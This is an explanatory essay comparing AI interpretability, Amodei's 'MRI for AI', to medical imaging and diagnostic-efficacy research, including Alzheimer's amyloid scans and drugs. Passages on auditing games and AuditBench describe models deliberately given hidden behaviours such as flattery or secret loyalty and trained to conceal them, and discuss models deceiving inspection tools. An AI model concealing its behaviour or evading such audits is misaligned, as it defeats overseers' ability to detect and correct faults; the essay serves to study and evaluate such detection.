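# Medical imaging, debuggers and code review as analogies for AI safety by inspection

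## The proposal to scan AI models as doctors scan patients

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network computes internally. Some researchers in the field hope to use it to make AI systems safe. Developers would examine the inside of a model, find what is wrong, fix it and examine the model again. This cycle is an inspection loop, where "inspection" means looking inside a system rather than only testing what it does. Its advocates tend to explain it by comparing it to a tool that already works in another field, such as a hospital's MRI scanner or the debugger programmers use to step through a program.

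How good a guide those tools are depends partly on what a neural network is and how it comes about.

### How training produces a network

A neural network is a very long calculation. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, software cuts the text into chunks called tokens and turns each one into numbers. The numbers pass through many layers of artificial neurons until the last layer produces a new token. According to Mint's *The search for consciousness inside LLMs*, repeating this process many times produces a sentence.

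A single neuron does very little. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and puts the sum through a simple fixed function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The inputs x differ from one piece of text to the next. The weights w stay the same after training and determine how the network responds. The network's activations are the outputs y that its neurons produce while it processes an input.

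Training sets the weights. The developers start from random values, run an example through the network and measure how far the output falls from the desired one as a single number, the loss L. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the training program moves every weight slightly in that direction (w becomes w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size). The program repeats this with example after example from an enormous body of text. The developers choose the architecture, the data and the objective, but nobody writes a rule such as "if the question is about a capital, find the country first". The rules that the network ends up following are a by-product of the weight adjustments.

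In his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic who has spent much of his career studying the internals of neural networks, contrasts these networks with ordinary software. Software engineers turn a design into source code, which is then compiled into a program. Training produces a network's numerical parameters directly from an objective, so there is no source code to read.

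Anyone who holds the model can read every weight and record every activation, but it is hard to know what they mean. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, and in image models some did (one neuron responded to cars, another to wheels). Most neurons in language models respond to a mix of unrelated things. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains why with a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 active together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". A network that uses combinations in this way can represent far more concepts than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition.

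They therefore look for features, patterns of activation that they can link to a concept. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed that features are the basic units of a network and that each corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. Features connected by weights form circuits, which carry out a step of computation. For example, when a user asks one of Anthropic's models for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers have to interpret which concept a feature represents, and they can be wrong. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

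Training adjusts a network's weights according to its outputs, so the network can produce the right outputs for reasons its developers would reject if they knew them. In serious cases, called misalignment, a model pursues aims or shows tendencies that its developers did not intend.

### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a long essay built around the medical comparison. He wrote that his company and the wider field had been trying for several years "to create the analogue of a highly precise and accurate MRI" for AI models. He traced many of the risks of AI to opacity, since developers who do not know a model's mechanisms cannot predict its misaligned behaviour and so cannot rule it out. Testing from outside is least useful for detecting deception, and Amodei likened it to finding out whether someone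 is a terrorist by asking them. He also argued that developers can currently discover jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model past its safeguards, only by stumbling on them, whereas seeing inside the model might let them block the whole class.

Amodei's confidence came from recent results. Anthropic's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features, to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model. They could also strengthen or weaken a feature. In the best-known demonstration, they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei acknowledged that the findings were incomplete. He thought even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the 30 million would be 3 per cent or less of the total.

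Amodei also conceded that a catalogue of features does not by itself make anything safer. To narrow that gap, Anthropic had run an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to work out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging but modest, because Amodei's description leaves open how many teams would have succeeded without the tools.

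Amodei's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for AI models, a checkup highly likely to find a wide range of problems. His list includes tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, weaknesses to jailbreaks, and the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use the scan alongside their training methods, much as a doctor might order an MRI to diagnose a disease, prescribe a drug, and order another MRI to check progress. He expected such formal tests to become a key part of how Anthropic decides whether to release its most capable models.

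He attached two dates to the proposal, and readers have tended to run them together. The first is a personal bet: he would "bet strongly" that interpretability will within 5 to 10 years be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. The second is a company goal, that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The goal is about detection only and promises no cure. Amodei did not say what counts as a problem, what share is "most", or how many false alarms a reliable detector may raise, so it would be hard to establish in 2027 whether Anthropic had met it. (In a team update of December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift over the past year from fully understanding networks towards nearer-term safety work.)

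Later accounts overstated both the 2027 goal and the 5-to-10-year forecast. Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported the goal correctly in the text, but the headline claims much more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* cites the essay for the statement that "AI companies project" 5 to 10 years, but the essay contains only one executive's bet.

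Amodei worried that a reliable scan would come too late. He thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, so by his own dates the scan might come three to nine years after the systems that most need it. He wanted more researchers in the field, and export controls on chips that might give researchers another year or two. But he opposed legally requiring an "AI MRI" for the time being, because he thought nobody could yet say what such a law should require companies to do.

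### The second chance that Olah described in 2019

The idea is older than the MRI comparison. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) gave his own interpretation of what he had learned from long exchanges with Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. According to Hubinger, the benefit Olah ranked highest was that interpretability gives developers a "mulligan", a golf term for a free second shot. Before deploying a model, they use every available tool to check that it learned the right thing. If it learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, they discard it and try again. Ideally they would do this throughout development, not only just before release.

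Olah wanted inspection to catch problems reliably instead of having to "get lucky", and his team measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher secretly alters a network, for instance to make it classify images containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A second researcher receives only the altered network and must work out exactly what changed, using interpretability tools and without looking at the cases the network gets wrong. Anthropic's later exercise with red and blue teams used the same design.

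Amodei's cycle is more ambitious than this because it involves treating a faulty model rather than discarding it. To discard a model, a developer needs to know that something is badly wrong with it, and perhaps roughly what, to avoid repeating the mistake. Treating the model requires knowing what the fault is and having a remedy that acts on it.

Hubinger and Amodei also differ on deception. Hubinger considers the second chance useful as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, while Amodei put deception first among the things the scan should find. The two positions are compatible if a model that deceives its users leaves internal traces that it does not or cannot disguise. Whether models leave such traces is an empirical question, and much of the case for an "MRI for AI" depends on the answer.

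Hubinger also attributed the software comparison to Olah, who expected that researchers could in effect run a compiler backwards and turn a network into code that people can read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel. Olah later likened a network's parameters to a compiled program in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. He also expected limits, guessing that models become easier to interpret as they approach human ability, because their concepts become crisper, but that beyond that point the concepts stay crisp and become alien.

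### "Model Medicine" and its Neural MRI

By 2026 the medical comparison was common in press coverage. Futurism's *Scientists Now Studying AI as a Novel Biological Organism*, for instance, compares tracing a model's computation to doctors' use of MRI. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), by Jihoon Jeong, a physician at a South Korean science institute, goes much further and proposes an entire clinical discipline for AI models, with fifteen branches that range from anatomy and genetics to therapeutics and epidemiology. Jeong thinks interpretability has reached the stage medicine was at in the sixteenth century, when Vesalius studied anatomy, or slightly past it, but still lacks the systematic bedside practice that William Osler introduced in the late nineteenth century.

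One part of the programme exists as working software. Jeong calls it Neural MRI, for "Model Resonance Imaging", and it has five modes named after hospital scans.

| Mode | What the hospital scan shows | What Neural MRI measures |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy, through contrast between tissues | Number and arrangement of layers and parameters |
| T2 | Fluid and swelling | Statistics of the weights in each layer |
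| fMRI | Brain regions active during a task | Activations while the model processes a prompt |
| DTI | Nerve tracts | Change in output when the software corrupts activations at one place |
| FLAIR | Lesions that fluid would otherwise mask | Outliers in attention, activations and confidence |

The underlying techniques are standard, and Jeong claims novelty only for how he organises them into a diagnosis. The T1 mode reports facts that a model's designers settled before training.

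Jeong tried the tool in four cases, on small open models from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Nearly all the work used a single prompt, "The capital of France is".

In the first case, Jeong scanned one Gemma model in all five modes to establish what a healthy scan looks like. The software marked one mode "Warning" and two "Notable", but he judged these results to be expected for such a model and pronounced it healthy. In the second case, he compared three models on three types of prompt and found that Gemma spreads activity across its layers, Llama concentrates it in the first two, and Qwen falls somewhere between. Jeong saw that this makes it difficult to choose a standard of health, because Llama looks diseased when judged against Gemma, and Gemma looks wasteful when judged against Llama.

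In the third case he compared Gemma with itself. He disturbed ten of its components in three ways each, by switching the component off, amplifying it, or replacing its activity with an average. None of the 30 disturbances changed the word the model predicted. But that word was "a", as in "The capital of France is a", and Gemma gave it a probability of only 20.7 per cent. The test showed that a vague continuation was hard to change.

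In the fourth case, Jeong compared each base model with its instruction-tuned version, which had been trained further to follow requests, and applied 24 disturbances. Gemma answered "Paris" only after tuning, and 8 of the 24 disturbances changed that answer. Llama's failures fell from 4 to 2, and its confidence in "Paris" rose from 24.4 to 69.8 per cent. Qwen had 3 failures both before and after tuning. Jeong concluded that tuning produces a fragile circuit where the base model had none, strengthens a weak one and leaves a strong one alone, and that a scan of the base model can therefore predict the outcome. But he drew this rule from the same three pairs of models that it is supposed to predict. He could have tested it by writing down a forecast for a fourth pair in advance.

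None of the four cases involves a known fault, planted or otherwise, so there is no way to work out how often the scanner would miss a fault or raise a false alarm. In the fourth case, instruction tuning stands in for treatment, though nobody had prescribed it because of a scan. Jeong acknowledges much of this. He writes that Neural MRI cannot diagnose a model, that normal ranges do not exist yet, that the software handles models of up to about 8 billion parameters, and that the therapeutic part of his framework is "entirely theoretical". He is less careful about the comparison itself, which he calls a "structural isomorphism" rather than a mere analogy because doctors and AI engineers both maintain complex systems whose internal states they cannot directly perceive. An isomorphism is an exact correspondence of parts and relations, and one shared difficulty does not establish that. Later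 in the paper, Jeong himself writes that every analogy has limits and lists the limits of this one among his open questions.

### Three claims, and what an analogy has to show

Amodei's cycle of scan, drug and second scan contains three claims, and each of them could be true while the others are false.

One claim behind the proposal is that inspection finds the fault. To test this, researchers need both faulty and sound models whose condition they know independently of the inspection. Sensitivity is the share of faulty models that the inspection flags, and specificity is the share of sound models that it clears. Neither figure is much use alone, since a tool that flags every model has perfect sensitivity. The auditing game partly meets this standard because someone other than the inspector knows the model's condition, but it also needs rounds in which nobody has altered the network.

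Another claim is that the finding leads to a correction. Developers can already retrain a misbehaving model without knowing the cause, so the finding is useful only if it helps them do better than they would have without it. The Golden Gate demonstration shows that adjusting a feature can change a model's behaviour, but not that turning down a harmful feature removes the fault and leaves the rest of the model intact. This claim is in one respect easier to test than its medical counterpart because, as Jeong points out, researchers can copy a model, treat one copy and leave an identical one untreated.

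Finally, a second inspection is supposed to confirm the correction. But the treatment may remove the sign that the scan picks up and leave the fault. Researchers can find out only by checking the second scan against something else, such as the model's later behaviour in situations where the fault would show. Amodei warned of a related problem in a footnote, saying that a scan loses its value as an independent check if developers use it too often to steer training.

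Medicine and software engineering have long experience with all three steps, so the comparisons are worth taking seriously. An argument from analogy with medicine holds that AI research can expect the same result as medicine because the two share certain properties. The argument works if the shared properties include those that produced the result in medicine, and the number of resemblances matters little. A hospital MRI and a map of a model's features both show a hidden interior, and if that view alone made patients better, the resemblance would be enough. If patients got better because doctors also knew what healthy tissue looks like and had a drug that worked against the disease, then AI developers need an equivalent of each. Jeong's second case, in which the choice of reference model determined which of the others looked ill, suggests that developers do not yet know what a healthy model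 looks like.

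## The steps between a medical image and a healthier patient

When CT scanners, which build cross-sections of the body from X-rays, came into use in the 1970s, radiologists had to work out how a scan contributes to a patient's recovery. The machines were very expensive, and radiologists feared that insurers and other payers would fund them only on evidence that they did some good. Patrick Bossuyt told this history in a 2019 keynote lecture, printed in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting*. He explained that such evidence is hard to produce because most scans do nothing for a patient by themselves, and any benefit depends on what doctors do with the radiologist's reading.

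The worry about payers eventually led to a scale that radiologists still use. *The efficacy of diagnostic imaging* (Fryback and Thornbury, 1991) arranged the evidence about an imaging method in six levels. A method must succeed at each level to succeed at the next, but success at one level does not guarantee success above it. "Efficacy" means benefit under ideal conditions, so the benefit in an ordinary hospital may be smaller.

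### The six levels

Level 1 is the technical quality of the image. *Cost–Risk–Benefit Analysis in Diagnostic Radiology* lists resolution, noise, greyscale range, sharpness and the patient's radiation dose among the things to measure. Engineers can measure all of these without knowing whether the patient is ill.

Level 2 is diagnostic accuracy, meaning how often the reading of the image matches the patient's actual condition. Researchers establish that condition separately, for instance by examining tissue under a microscope. Accuracy at this level depends on both the scanner and the radiologist who interprets the image.

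Level 3 is a change in how the doctor who ordered the scan thinks about the diagnosis. An accurate scan may change nothing if it confirms a diagnosis the doctor was already sure of. Researchers can check by recording the diagnosis before and after the result comes in. Level 4 is a change in the type, dose or frequency of treatment. A doctor may revise a diagnosis and still prescribe the same thing, since different conditions can call for the same treatment.

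At level 5 the patient lives longer, suffers less, or avoids further tests and procedures. Level 6 is the balance of costs and benefits for society as a whole, including harm to other patients when radiologists are too busy to give their scans proper attention.

*Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, describes a good scan that does little for the patient. A highly trained radiologist reads a high-quality MRI of a previously healthy 42-year-old with two weeks of non-specific low back pain. The scan succeeds at levels 1 and 2, but it may bring less benefit than an average-quality head CT of a 25-year-old painter who has fallen off a ladder. *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (Waite, Brady and colleagues, 2026) compares a similar pair of patients and explains that when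 a patient is at high risk of bleeding inside the skull, even a poor scan is more likely to reveal something that changes the treatment.

Those patients are hypothetical, but there are figures for a comparable case. Waite and colleagues cite a study of trauma patients in which doctors ordered 38 per cent of the CT scans to protect themselves from liability. The findings changed the care of only 2.2 per cent of the patients who had such scans. The pictures may have been excellent and the readings correct, and in about 98 cases out of 100 the chain still broke before level 4. (Whether the other two patients benefited enough to justify scanning all hundred is a question for levels 5 and 6.)

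Waite and colleagues write that radiology studies rarely go beyond levels 1 and 2 of the scale, and that researchers often assume an accurate scan will benefit patients. They name lung-cancer screening, which is associated with lower mortality, as an exception. According to *Beyond Accuracy*, the trials of laboratory tests that manufacturers run for American regulators also mostly produce evidence for levels 1 and 2, which may not be enough to persuade payers to cover the tests.

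### How an accurate test can raise mostly false alarms

The usual measures at level 2 are sensitivity and specificity, applied to ill and healthy people instead of faulty and sound models. A patient with a positive result wants to know the chance of being ill, which neither measure gives. That chance is the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on how common the disease is as well as on the test.

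Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity, and 1 per cent of them are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Test negative | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The test finds 90 of the 100 cases and misses 10. It also raises 495 false alarms, 5 per cent of the 9,900 healthy people, so only 90 of the 585 positive results are real. With p for the share of people who are ill, the general formula is:

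positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

For this test it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent. If half of the 10,000 people were ill, about 95 per cent of the same test's alarms would be correct. Real screening involves much lower rates of disease. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports three or four breast cancers for every 1,000 women screened in North America. At four per 1,000, about 7 per cent of the example test's alarms would be correct.

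Negative results are far more reliable, since 9,405 of the 9,415 are correct. But even a test that cleared everybody, and so found no disease, would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Doctors deal with false alarms by testing again. If the 585 people with positive results take a second, equally accurate test whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 81 ill people and 25 healthy ones test positive again. Roughly three in four of the remaining positives are real, but the two tests together miss 19 of the 100 cases, compared with 10 for the first test alone.

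The same arithmetic applies to the inside of an AI model. The next table replaces the people with 10,000 features of one model and supposes that 1 per cent of them are harmful. The numbers are invented, because nobody has established what share of a real model's features is harmful or how accurately a tool could identify them.

| Illustration | Harmful features | Harmless features | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
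| Tool flags the feature | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Tool clears the feature | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Again, about 15 per cent of the flagged features are flagged correctly. With the 30 million features that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean about 1.5 million false alarms, which a person or another program would have to check.

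The two tables differ because a false alarm about one patient doesn't affect the other patients, whereas the 10,000 features all belong to the same model. If one flagged feature were enough to stop a release, a tool with this error rate would stop every release, because even a sound model would set off about 500 alarms. To clear a sound model nine times out of ten, the tool would have to raise false alarms on no more than about one harmless feature in 100,000, assuming its errors are independent. So a developer who reports that a tool is 95 per cent specific has to say whether the figure applies to features or to whole models.

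An inspector may not need to find all 100 harmful features, since a serious fault might involve many of them and finding two or three could be enough to expose it. Sorting harmful features from harmless ones may be the harder problem. A feature that represents lying is presumably useful to a model that summarises crime novels, and whether it counts as harmful depends on what the model uses it for.

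### What radiologists overlook

When people read a test by eye, its sensitivity varies with what they are looking for and how often they expect to find it. The worked example, however, treats sensitivity as fixed at 90 per cent.

The best-known demonstration is *The invisible gorilla strikes again* (Drew, Vo and Wolfe, 2013), in which 24 radiologists searched five sets of chest CT images for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, although eye-tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. All 25 people without medical training who did the same task also missed it.

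Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) review this experiment and others like it in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. (Inattentional blindness is failing to notice something visible and unexpected while attending to another task.) They point out that only 4 of the 49 participants saw the gorilla, too few to show whether expertise helps. The published account also does not specify exactly which answers counted as noticing.

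A more obvious objection is that radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas, so *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested whether they would notice something they ought to report. Fifty radiologists and radiology trainees marked lung nodules on a series of chest scans, the last of which also contained a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Thirty-three missed the mass, and 15 missed swollen lymph nodes on the same scan. Neither years of experience nor the number of scans read per week predicted who missed the mass.

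Williams and colleagues then showed the scan to 30 other radiologists with a checklist of possible abnormalities that included a breast mass. Only one missed it. The comparison with the first group is imperfect, because the checklist was a stronger hint than a doctor's request would normally contain and the second group worked online on their own devices. Still, the mass was easy to see for people who had a reason to look for it. Hults and colleagues report a similar contrast with MRI scans of 60 patients with known lesions. Neuroradiologists on a routine read missed the lesions in 21 patients, whereas two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60 patients.

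Amodei hopes for a checkup that finds a wide range of problems, but if people read the scan, they are likely to be best at finding the faults they already have in mind.

Rarity makes readers more likely to miss a target, even when they know exactly what they are looking for. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that the volunteers missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

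Haste may partly explain this. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many of the misses disappeared when people could take back an answer they had given too quickly. A later study, Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect*, suggests that very rare targets remain a problem. It analysed millions of searches in which players of a game looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, and the Association for Psychological Science summarises the results in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, and some signs of breast cancer are rarer than that.

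The best evidence that the effect occurs among doctors in the clinic, as well as among volunteers and game players, comes from *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, into the normal screening work of a hospital practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3 to about 1 per cent, and no radiologist reported recognising an added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the images showed cancer.

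The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The clinic figure is consistent with the estimate in *The message matters* that initial screening misses 20 to 40 per cent of cancers.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the frequency of cancer, as Evans and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that motivation, at least, should have helped radiologists perform better in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. The pressure of an ordinary working day may also have affected the results, and their design cannot rule this out. To vary only the frequency, they would have needed radiologists to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory.

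Radiologists may have seen the cancers just as well in the clinic as in the laboratory but demanded more evidence before reporting one. Earlier laboratory work by Gur and colleagues supports this explanation, since the frequency of disease changed readers' confidence ratings but not their overall ability to tell ill patients from healthy ones. If it is correct, false alarms should fall as misses rise. In the mammogram study, the false alarm rate was 27 per cent in the laboratory and 20 per cent in the clinic, though the difference was not statistically significant.

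### Interpretability on the same scale

Researchers have already applied the six levels to AI software that helps doctors read scans. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* uses them to sort the evidence for 100 commercial products. *Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adds a seventh level, "local efficacy", because a product that works in one hospital may not work in another. The levels also suit research on the inside of neural networks, with the developer in place of the doctor and the model in place of the patient.

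| Level | What a study of a neural network has to show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical quality | The features account for the model's activations and have coherent meanings | Much |
| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | The tool flags faulty models and clears sound ones | Some on faulty models, little on sound ones |
| 3. Effect on thinking | Investigators reach better conclusions with the tool than without it | Some, mixed |
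| 4. Effect on treatment | Developers retrain, restrict or withhold a model because of the finding | Little |
| 5. Outcome | The model then behaves better than it would have without the inspection | Little, mostly for narrow tasks |
| 6. Value to society | The benefit justifies the cost | Very little |

A catalogue of millions of features is a level 1 result, and so are most of the readings from Jeong's Neural MRI. Jeong classes interpretability as anatomy and physiology, and treats benchmarks as the diagnostic tests. The auditing games, which use planted faults, reach level 2.

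*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the step from level 2 to level 3. The researchers built 56 planted-flaw models, meaning models deliberately given a known fault. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and was further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses about the behaviour each time, so that the researchers could measure what each tool added.

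With ordinary conversation alone, the agent named the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of its runs. The most useful tool raised this to 58.0 per cent without looking inside the model, by having a second AI system write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for some of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, the method behind Anthropic's 30 million features, brought little benefit on any type of model, and one technique meant to make the models more honest cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

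Some tools did not help the agent even though the researchers, judging the output separately, found accurate clues in it. Sheshadri and colleagues give three reasons: the agent used the tool too little, could not tell useful clues from noise, or did not turn the evidence into a hypothesis. The second is to be expected from the base-rate arithmetic. The autoencoder tool listed the 50 strongest features for each chunk of text across 50 general prompts, and probably few of these concerned the hidden behaviour, even after filtering. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable investigator might make better use of the same clues.

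Every one of the 56 models had a fault, and the agent succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. The scores therefore resemble sensitivity and don't measure how often the agent would flag a sound model. A better test would follow the design of the mammogram study. Researchers would slip a few models with planted flaws into a long series of sound ones without telling the investigator. We don't know whether AI agents also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, but the human reviewers who work with them probably do.

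Evidence is scarcer at level 4. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability by whether it leads people to decisions they would not otherwise have made, which is close to what Fryback and Thornbury asked of a scan. They describe widespread concern that the field has done little to change models, training, deployment or policy. An analysis they cite found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom as the reason for changing how they train or evaluate a model. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability marked 21.8 per cent of submissions as insufficiently actionable.

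Some results reach level 5, mostly for limited and measurable goals. Orgad and colleagues cite influence functions, which estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. Koh and Liang used them in 2017 to find mislabelled examples and make a model more accurate. In 2025 Agia and colleagues used them to discard harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and the robot reached state-of-the-art performance using a third of the original data.

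A result at this level also needs to be compared with simpler remedies, as a new drug is compared with the existing one. Orgad and colleagues cite AxBench, a benchmark of methods for steering a language model's behaviour, on which prompting and ordinary fine-tuning often did better than the methods based on interpretability.

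## When better diagnosis helped patients and when it did not

Alzheimer's disease is a clear case of diagnosis improving faster than treatment. A protein called amyloid builds up in the patient's brain in clumps known as plaques. Pathologists used to confirm plaques under a microscope, usually after the patient had died. Positron emission tomography (PET) made them visible in living people. A doctor injects a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to the plaques, and the scanner maps where it collects.

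### Alzheimer's plaques before there was a drug

*Imaging brain amyloid in Alzheimer's disease with Pittsburgh Compound-B* (2004) describes the first human study of one such tracer, in 16 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease and 9 healthy people. The patients' frontal cortex retained 1.94 times as much tracer as that of the healthy group, and other regions where amyloid collects retained 1.5 to 1.8 times as much. The two groups did not differ in the cerebellum and other areas that usually have few plaques. This suggests that the scans were detecting plaques rather than a general difference between ill and healthy brains.

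The tracer did well at the lowest level of the six-level scale for imaging, but doctors could not remove the plaques it revealed. The plaques also did not reliably show who was ill. *Sex-specific risk of cardiovascular disease and cognitive decline* cites studies of people with normal cognition, in which 5.7 per cent of those in their fifties and 19.0 per cent of those in their sixties had as much tracer in the brain as Alzheimer's patients. In a group with an average age of 79, 33 per cent had a high reading. Some of these people may have been in the early stages of the disease, but their doctors could not tell which ones and had no treatment to offer them.

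In the mid-nineteenth century, physicians in Vienna learned to locate disease in the chest by tapping and listening, and they checked their diagnoses against autopsies. But they had few effective remedies for what they found, and some came to doubt treatment altogether, an attitude historians call therapeutic nihilism.

Doctors with an amyloid scan could at least change their advice. *Amyloid PET and clinical management in a diverse, cognitively impaired population* describes how Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid for the scans within studies of their usefulness. The largest study was IDEAS, in which 946 dementia specialists enrolled 21,949 patients. According to *Clinical Impact of Amyloid PET in Diverse Medicare Beneficiaries with Cognitive Impairment*, the scan changed the management of more than 60 per cent of patients. In other studies, according to *Quantification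 of amyloid PET for future clinical use*, scans changed management in 37 to 72 per cent of cases and the diagnosed cause in 25 to 31 per cent.

These figures are high for level 4 of the scale, a change in treatment. In New IDEAS, a follow-up study, doctors wrote down what they would do without a scan, and researchers compared this with what the doctors had done 90 days after the scan. Changes in drugs counted, as did changes in counselling about safety or planning for the future. There was no group of similar patients without a scan, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. The original study also admitted only patients whose cause of illness was uncertain and whose doctors expected the result to matter, as *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Amyloid PET Positivity* explains, so the 60 per cent figure doesn't apply to everyone with memory problems.

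Some of the changes were probably worthwhile. *Amyloid PET and changes in clinical management among ethnoracially diverse and clinically atypical individuals* reports that 65.4 per cent of the 4,363 participants in New IDEAS had a positive scan. Specialists could look for another cause in the remaining third, and families could plan with more certainty. But a change in a patient's care plan does not show that the patient lived better or longer.

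### What the drugs did to the plaques and to the patients

Drug companies spent years developing antibodies that help the body clear amyloid, but in many early trials the drugs did not slow Alzheimer's disease. In 2021 the American drug regulator, the FDA, approved one of these antibodies, aducanumab, because it reduced amyloid plaques. The FDA used its accelerated pathway, which accepts a measurement that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Critics and defenders of the drug disagreed about whether fewer plaques on a scan were enough reason to expect patients to benefit. Critics objected that the drug had not slowed decline in one of its two large trials, while defenders pointed to the other, in which patients on the high dose had declined more slowly.

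Lecanemab took the same route in January 2023, according to *Anti-Amyloid Immunotherapies for Alzheimer's Disease*. It had stronger evidence, and that July it became the first drug of its kind to win full approval, according to *The search for clarity regarding "clinically meaningful outcomes" in Alzheimer disease*. In *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, Van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease to the drug or a placebo. A similar trial tested donanemab, another antibody, in 1,736 people. Both trials measured impairment on an 18-point scale, on which a higher score is worse.

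| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Length of trial | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average worsening on the drug | 1.21 points | 1.72 points |
| Average worsening on placebo | 1.66 points | 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| Brain swelling or fluid on MRI, drug | 12.6% | 24.0% |
| Brain swelling or fluid on MRI, placebo | 1.7% | 2.1% |

Patients on either drug declined a little over a quarter more slowly than those on placebo. The change on the scan was much larger. Researchers measure amyloid in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with mild Alzheimer's disease. *The Centiloid Scale in Amyloid PET Imaging* reports that amyloid fell by 55 centiloids on lecanemab and rose by 3 or 4 on placebo. In the donanemab trial, anyone below 24.1 centiloids counted as clear of plaques.

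This is the full cycle Amodei described for AI models: a scan, a drug and a second scan. The second scan correctly showed that the drug had removed most of its target, but the patients kept getting worse. Plaques may be only part of the cause, or they may set off damage that continues after they are gone.

The donanemab researchers used a second kind of PET scan to sort patients by tau, another protein, which builds up as the disease advances. On a 144-point scale of thinking and daily functioning, patients with low or medium tau declined 3.25 points less on the drug than on placebo. The difference was 2.92 points in the whole group, which included patients with high tau. As percentages, the drug slowed decline by 35 per cent in the first group and 22 per cent in the whole group. These percentages fit the idea that treatment works better early, but much of the difference between them arises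 because patients with advanced disease decline faster on placebo.

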